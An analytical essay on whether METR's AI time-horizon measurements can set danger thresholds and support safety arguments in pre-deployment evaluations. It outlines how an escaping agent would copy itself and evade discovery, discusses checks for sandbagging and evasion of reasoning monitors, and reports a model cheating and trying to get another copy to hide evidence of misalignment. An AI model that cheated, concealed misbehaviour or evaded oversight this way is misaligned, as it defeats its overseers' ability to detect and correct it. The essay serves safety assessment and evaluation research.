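The shape of the trend matters again at thresholds this distant. Kwa, writing for METR, thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI as capable as people at everything would have an infinite horizon. But he points out that the AI Futures model is extremely sensitive to how much faster they grow. Changing one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", moves the model's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for setting it.

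A simple version shows why. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r). Starting from 40 hours, with the next doubling taking 3.6 months, the wait is:

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Three working years | 19 months | 26 months | 36 months |

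These figures assume a required success rate of 50%. If the required rate is 80%, the starting horizon is about a fifth as long, which adds roughly eight months under steady growth.

A developer that began a 12-month safeguards programme in September 2026 would finish in time for every entry in this table. If the danger instead begins at a time horizon of one working month, the developer would finish too late at all but the slowest of the doubling times above. Whether this developer finishes in time therefore depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the measurements.

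### Thresholds that are not task lengths

Companies may define a dangerous capability by something other than time horizon. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

Converting a time horizon into such a speed-up requires much more information. Kwa says it requires measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the work themselves. Suppose a company hands half of its research hours to agents, and checking the results takes a fifth of the time the work would have taken. Research that took 100 hours now takes 60, a speed-up of 1.67. To double its pace, the company would have to hand over 62.5% of the hours, or 83% if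 checking takes two-fifths of the time.

The horizon needed for that depends on the mix of work. If each doubling of the horizon made another 10% of research hours suitable for agents, the difference in checking alone would shift the date by more than seven months. Progress could also be slower, because doubling the horizon does not halve the human effort. Kwa expects agents that fail half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure would take people longer to sort out. The calculation also leaves out the computing time for experiments, which agents cannot shorten just by writing code faster.

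OpenAI's survey of its researchers offers another rough estimate. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are weak evidence because they are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but unlike a time horizon, they concern the quantity that Anthropic's threshold refers to.

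Companies appear to be reaching thresholds of this kind long before agents have year-long horizons. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interprets the evidence from inside Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed its threshold. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has determined that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. At the time, the longest horizon reported from METR's tests was about a working week.

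An automated coder is a more demanding milestone, so this does not refute the claim that it requires a one-year time horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control of the process at Anthropic. But a developer that must have safeguards in place when research accelerates should not wait until models reach the horizon that full automation would require.

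### An agent that sustains itself

The threshold is even harder to set for an agent that escapes and keeps itself running without permission. It would have to copy itself to outside computers, pay for or steal the machines it runs on, and avoid discovery. Forecasters can guess how long a skilled person would need for each step, and METR has used its own thresholds in its reports on individual models. But no one has watched an agent complete all the steps and recorded the time horizon at which this first happened.

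Even with perfect estimates of the human times, it is unclear which length to use. Suppose an escape takes 160 hours, split into eight steps of 20 hours each. If the agent can save its progress and retry a failed step, the relevant length may be closer to 20 hours than to 160. The difference is three doublings, or almost 11 months.

For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and the slope that best predicted unseen tasks, METR's curve gives a 64% chance of success on a 20-hour step. If the steps are independent, the agent has only a 3% chance of completing eight such steps, each at the first attempt, but a 69% chance with up to two retries per step. Real retries help less, because failures tend to repeat. The same curve gives a 24% chance of success on a single 160-hour task.

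Other parts of the plan depend on things that a time horizon does not measure:

- **Reliability.** Kwa notes that some tasks are worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. An escaping agent may face steps like this, where one mistake ends the attempt. On the same curve, 98% success on a 20-hour step requires a 50% horizon of about 2,050 hours, roughly a working year. This is a long extrapolation, but it shows how a demand for reliability can turn a short task into a distant threshold.
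- **Stealth.** According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. An agent's ability to hide can therefore improve from one release to the next, whatever happens to its horizon.
- **Money and computers.** OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October 2026 at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An agent that worked at the higher rate for 30 days would use $690,000 of computing. One running on stolen weights would not pay list prices, but it would still need the chips.

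If a plan needs all of these, the danger begins only when the last one is in place. A long horizon can then be necessary but not sufficient, so the formula gives the earliest possible date rather than the expected one.

In a safety case based on inability, a developer needs to show only that the agent lacks one requirement for escape, so it does not matter that a longer horizon would leave other obstacles. But the developer must also show that the horizon is necessary. A human accomplice can remove that requirement by taking over the difficult parts, and so can a plan that many copies of an agent carry out in pieces. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents earlier in 2026, when the best measured horizons were still far below a month. As far as is publicly known, those agents did not set up lasting copies of themselves, but the incidents are a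 reason not to assume that serious harm starts only at a horizon of a month.

### Whether forecasters rely on the trend alone

Some forecasts come mostly from the trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* took tenfold annual growth as a sign that general AI might be about three years away, while expecting growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, three years of tenfold growth would give a horizon of 5,300 hours, or 2.7 working years. If growth fell back to threefold per year after the first year, the horizon would be about 480 hours, or three working months. A three-year timeline could therefore assume either of two thresholds for general AI, one 11 times as long as the other.

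The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on much more than the time-horizon trend, as its November 2026 update shows. All of its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. As thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the largest reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

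No plausible correction to the measured horizons could have moved the forecast by three years. At 3.6 months per doubling, three years is ten doublings, so the horizons would have had to be about a thousand times too short.

The new forecast is also earlier than the trend implies. In April, Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder was a time horizon of one working year, which steady growth from GPT-6 Astra's horizon would reach around May 2028. A superhuman researcher must also be able to program, so it should not arrive before the automated coder. To reach one working year by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every 2.8 months on average, about 30% faster than the latest rate. That is plausible if AI keeps speeding up research, but it is an assumption about the future, and METR has not measured it.

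The main obstacle to automating AI research may be "research taste", the ability to come up with better ideas and choose among them, rather than task length. thezvi says much of the discussion treats it as the main reason AI companies still need people. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choices like a new research direction, because it takes a long time to find out whether they were right. An AI could therefore have a one-year horizon on checkable tasks and still depend on people to decide what to work on. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

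Forecasters can reasonably use evidence beyond the trend, since the trend doesn't show why progress is speeding up or what will limit it. But outsiders can't check the finding that moved Lifland's forecast by three years as thoroughly as they can check METR's horizons, which they can recalculate from published data, disputing any step. This is because METR's public report on Anthropic leaves out most of the key evidence.

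## Arguing from time horizons in third-party pre-deployment evaluations

In a third-party pre-deployment evaluation, a body other than the developer tests a model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to March 2023, when METR worked with the developers of GPT-4 and Claude. Since August 2025, METR has used time horizons in its evaluations of OpenAI's models to argue that the models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These evaluations are the closest public counterparts to the inability argument in the running example, but METR has to defend the danger threshold as well as the horizon.

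### The argument about GPT-5

METR made the argument first for GPT-5. METR restated it three months later in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI built for coding. It has five steps:

1. AI is unlikely to take over from humans unless it can either automate AI research or keep itself running without human help.
2. Both would require abilities well beyond those of an agent with GPT-5's time horizon, which METR measured at 2 hours 17 minutes.
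3. GPT-5 is on trend, so a slightly better successor would still fall short.
4. GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to METR's questions, give no sign that the tests understated its ability.
5. Catastrophe by these routes is therefore very unlikely, both from GPT-5 and from models a little beyond it.

METR defines research automation as AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that otherwise causes AI abilities to grow rapidly. The other danger, rogue replication, requires an AI system that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently, and evade shutdown. For GPT-5, METR also considered sabotage inside AI companies. It left this out in November because it had trouble deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

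METR thinks these dangers are distant because of what the dangers would require in practice. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. If people spend more than a tenth of the original time checking the agents' code, the speed-up stays below ten even if the agents work instantly. A self-replicating agent would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

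In November, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, but it did not say what horizon would be long enough. GPT-5's horizon would have to double just over three times to reach 20 hours, which would take about a year at four months per doubling and nearly two years at seven.

METR allowed such a large margin partly because agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. It noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It also cited its own randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, which appears in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). With AI tools from early 2025, the developers took 19% longer to finish tasks, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

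METR's claim about models "a little beyond" GPT-5 covered only improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. On the suite METR used at the time, that step took the horizon from 94 minutes to a little over two and a quarter hours, or about half a doubling. A similar step beyond GPT-5 would reach about 3 hours 20 minutes. This size limit makes the claim partly circular, because the claim wouldn't apply if the next model improved by more. METR acknowledged the problem and switched to forecasts over a fixed period of time.

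### What METR took on trust

A short measured horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying, the set-up let it show what it could do, and OpenAI wasn't holding back relevant information. METR therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. OpenAI gave these assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| OpenAI's assurance | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not suppress relevant abilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The horizon could be too short, and the model's written reasoning might not reveal it |
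| The measured abilities fit the growth in effective training compute, and OpenAI has no particular reason to think the reasoning is harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model could be a leap that the tests missed |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that contradicts the results, and has shared any tools known to improve performance drastically | Agents inside OpenAI could complete much longer tasks than METR's agents |
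| OpenAI doesn't rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversee its security-critical actions | The model could tamper with evidence or safeguards |
| Confidential information supports the assumptions behind METR's 20-hour bound | OpenAI's next models could exceed the bound |

(Effective training compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

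METR could check some of them indirectly. For example, it tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the time horizon fell to less than an hour. It also allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. These results make it less likely that a poor set-up hid much ability, although METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks as its main scaffold.

The check for deliberate underperformance was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 31 from RE-Bench and the rest from tests of how models behave. An AI monitor flagged seven for signs of underperformance, but METR reviewed them and found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. Even if the 31 RE-Bench transcripts were a fair sample, the monitor's failure to catch any real cases is consistent with the model holding back in up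 to about 12% of such runs (at 95% confidence).

The terms of METR's access probably kept it from examining more of the suite. OpenAI provided the visible reasoning without guaranteeing that it would not keep the data (zero data retention), and METR requires that guarantee for its private tasks. The check therefore excluded most of the HCAST runs, which largely determine the horizon. It also depends on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

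METR also had little time. An evaluation normally takes it at least one to two weeks. It received an early version of the model on November 4, 2025. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and said that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later.

Training on the test tasks would invalidate most benchmark results, but it is less of a problem for an argument that a model's time horizon is too short to be dangerous. It would make the model look more capable than it is, so the true safety margin would be wider than the measured one. It could still distort a forecast if developers trained on the tests more with each generation.

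METR is funded by donations rather than fees from developers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The absence of alarming reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if METR could publish freely, because the public might never learn of a report that a developer had blocked.

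### Projecting six months ahead

The two dangers METR considered could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so an evaluation of the finished model could come too late. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore estimated the worst case for OpenAI's models over the following six months and argued that even in that case the models would be safe.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, so METR judged the model to be on trend and extrapolated in three steps:

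1. Resample the tasks and results many times, as for a confidence interval. Each sample gives a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. Start each projection 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in internal use by then.
3. For each future date, take the horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceed.

The worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Reaching that from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would take 2.3 doublings, or one about every 12 weeks after allowing for the 60-day head start. From the top of the interval, it would take only 1.2 doublings, or one about every five months. The worst case therefore used quite cautious assumptions about how fast OpenAI's time horizons were growing, how long they already were, or both.

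METR believed that most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. An agent with a time horizon below that would still fail more than half the time at jobs like writing a text adventure game to a specification, which would take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. METR gave this job and another of similar length to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it. The models failed all five attempts at each job.

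METR also tested how much its scoring choices mattered, but mainly for the current model. Counting reward hacks as successes raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven problematic tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Doing both raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval up to 17.4 hours, a result METR still considered far from concerning. That is fair for the model itself, but if the projection had started from 5 hours 15 minutes and grown at the same rate, the worst case for April would have been about 26 hours, well above the 20-hour bound.

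METR could hardly have confirmed the worst case with this suite if it had come true. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks, and METR says both figures are biased upward. An agent with a 13-hour horizon would therefore have been near the limit of what METR could measure, and METR might not have been able to show that its horizon was below 20 hours.

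METR noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. It made this one conditional on no break in the trend, such as from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the projection hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on a break in the trend. An independent way to spot such breaks early would solve this, and METR hoped to develop one with AI companies.

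### The projection and the outcome

By May 2026, METR had published these estimates for models near the projected date:

| Model | Developer | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected worst case for April 2026 | OpenAI | 13.4 hours | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | About 6.5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

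The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Aigazine and probably predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This model is the closer comparison because METR's projection was about OpenAI's models, and its figure is only about half the projected worst case. Opus 4.6 came close to that worst case two months early. Mythos Preview seems to have exceeded it, although the lower end of its interval is well below 13 hours.

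A limit for one developer was therefore a poor limit for the industry. The gap between developers was already visible when METR published. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, 1.8 times as long as that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 in the October 2026 data, so METR's later changes to its method barely altered the figure. If METR had scaled its projection to start from Opus 4.5, the worst case would have been about 24 hours rather than 13.

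The comparison is less useful as a test of METR's method. METR changed its task suite in January, between the projection and the outcome, which lengthened Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Scaling the projected worst case by those factors gives 15 to 21 hours, so Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" may not have exceeded it. METR's estimates for both Anthropic models were also close to the suite's ceiling. In a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein warned about Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

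If METR's method works as intended, about one projection in 40 should fail. One result, even a clean one, would do little to show whether the real rate is one in 40 or one in five. Because of the 60-day head start, the projection also covered models OpenAI had not released, and METR's public estimates can't show how capable those models were in April.

METR's conclusion appears to have held up better than its margin. By October 2026, METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of about two, far short of the tenfold threshold. But according to staff estimates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's newest internal model had already produced a 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity, enough to cross that threshold, while the company's progress had only doubled. Those estimates are weak evidence, but the definition of the threshold should specify whether it applies to a person's work or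 a company's progress.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than METR had in its November evaluation. METR received the final version, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to its questionnaire. But the model cheated so often that METR could not establish a reliable horizon. Counting cheating as success lengthened the horizon by a factor of more than 20, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

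METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based both judgments on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

This changed the trend's role in the argument. METR had measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and found that it fitted the trend. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the trend to decide which horizons were believable. METR's earlier projection had set aside the possibility of a sudden leap in ability, and the horizon could no longer rule one out. The main protection against missing such a leap was now a set of scores from the developer.

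Being on trend was also less reassuring than it had been seven months earlier. If the longest horizon was 12 hours in February, doubling every 131 days would have brought it to about 25 hours by late June, and doubling every 89 days to about 35 hours. Both figures exceed the 20 hours that METR had argued in November was still safe. METR may well have been right that GPT-5.6 Sol could not automate AI research, since it never estimated that danger begins at 20 hours. But that conclusion can no longer rest on the horizon being below 20 hours, and METR did not propose a higher safe limit.

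The conclusion was also narrower. Full automation of AI research is probably harder to reach than a tenfold speed-up, because people might still have to choose what to investigate even if an AI did all the engineering. METR also drew no separate conclusion about rogue replication.

METR drew some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report this, it would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also credits OpenAI with describing such behaviour in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

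This is some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works, but mostly on behaviour the model makes little effort to hide. A company whose monitoring caught 90% of clumsy misbehaviour and 10% of careful misbehaviour would report many clumsy incidents and few careful ones, whether careful misbehaviour was rare or fairly common. METR says an outside evaluator can't use a traditional pre-deployment evaluation to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

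METR had already begun to assess whole companies as well as single models. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the GPT-5 evaluation inspired it to extend its risk assessments across the industry. In its study inside Anthropic a year later, METR no longer had to rely on the company's account of how fast its models were improving, but because of redactions, the public still has to rely on METR's. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues published later that month are for public models, so they do not come from a pre-deployment evaluation.

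### Where the argument breaks

The table shows how much room each estimate left below 20 hours, and how much would remain if all horizons were really twice as long:

| Estimate | Horizon | Doublings left before 20 hours | If horizons are twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Projected worst case for April 2026 | 13.4 hours | 0.6 | None |
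| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating as failure (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 0.8 | None |

A twofold error in the level of the time horizons would not have threatened METR's conclusions about either of the 2025 models. Both models would also stay on trend, because the error multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The projection is more sensitive to such an error, since doubling its worst case gives nearly 27 hours. METR's figure already includes part of that error because it allows for chance in the choice of tasks, but it does not allow for a systematic error in the human times.

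The suite's ceiling weakens the argument more than an error in the estimated horizon would. Without an upper limit on the model's horizon, METR cannot show that it is below the dangerous level or that it is on trend rather than far ahead, and the projection has no reliable starting point. The argument then rests on the judgment that the dangers are distant and on evidence from outside the suite. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite should make the horizon measurable again for a while, but they do not settle how to score a model that cheats.

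METR's assumption that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks now has less support, but it still has some. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) says new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike the tools in its 2025 trial. The true gain was probably larger than the data showed, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google still show a large gap on research work, but the 2025 trial is no longer a good reason to treat benchmark horizons as upper limits on usefulness.

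The developer's assurances matter most for the claim that the tests did not understate a model's ability. METR can try other scaffolds and larger budgets on its own, but only OpenAI knows exactly how it trained a model or what its best internal tools can do. These assurances become more important as the margin shrinks. If OpenAI had an undisclosed tool that doubled its agents' horizons, METR's August 2025 conclusion about GPT-5 would still have held, with a margin of two more doublings. By June 2026, the same tool would have eliminated the entire remaining margin.

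### Horizons in developers' own frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds for AI research by AI's effect on that research, so a time horizon serves at most as supporting evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max states that the model does not reach High, the level just below Critical, for AI self-improvement. METR also used OpenAI's levels in its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, although it reached that conclusion without a firm time-horizon estimate.

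Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, so it has tracked the pace of progress in its system cards. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. 80,000 Hours recounts that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Three months later, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it. Both could have been right at the time, because the newest internal models finished training in between. A time horizon could not have settled the question, because nobody has established which horizon corresponds to a doubled pace of research. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

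Thresholds of this kind track the danger more directly than a number of hours does, but they leave more to the developer's judgment. A developer could still use a horizon as a tripwire by agreeing in advance that, once the upper end of an evaluator's interval for a model reaches a stated number of hours, the developer will stop arguing that the model is incapable and will have to show that its safeguards work. METR's 20 hours would have been a natural choice in November 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed that threshold seven months later under all of METR's scoring rules, because even the strictest gave an interval that reached 40 hours.
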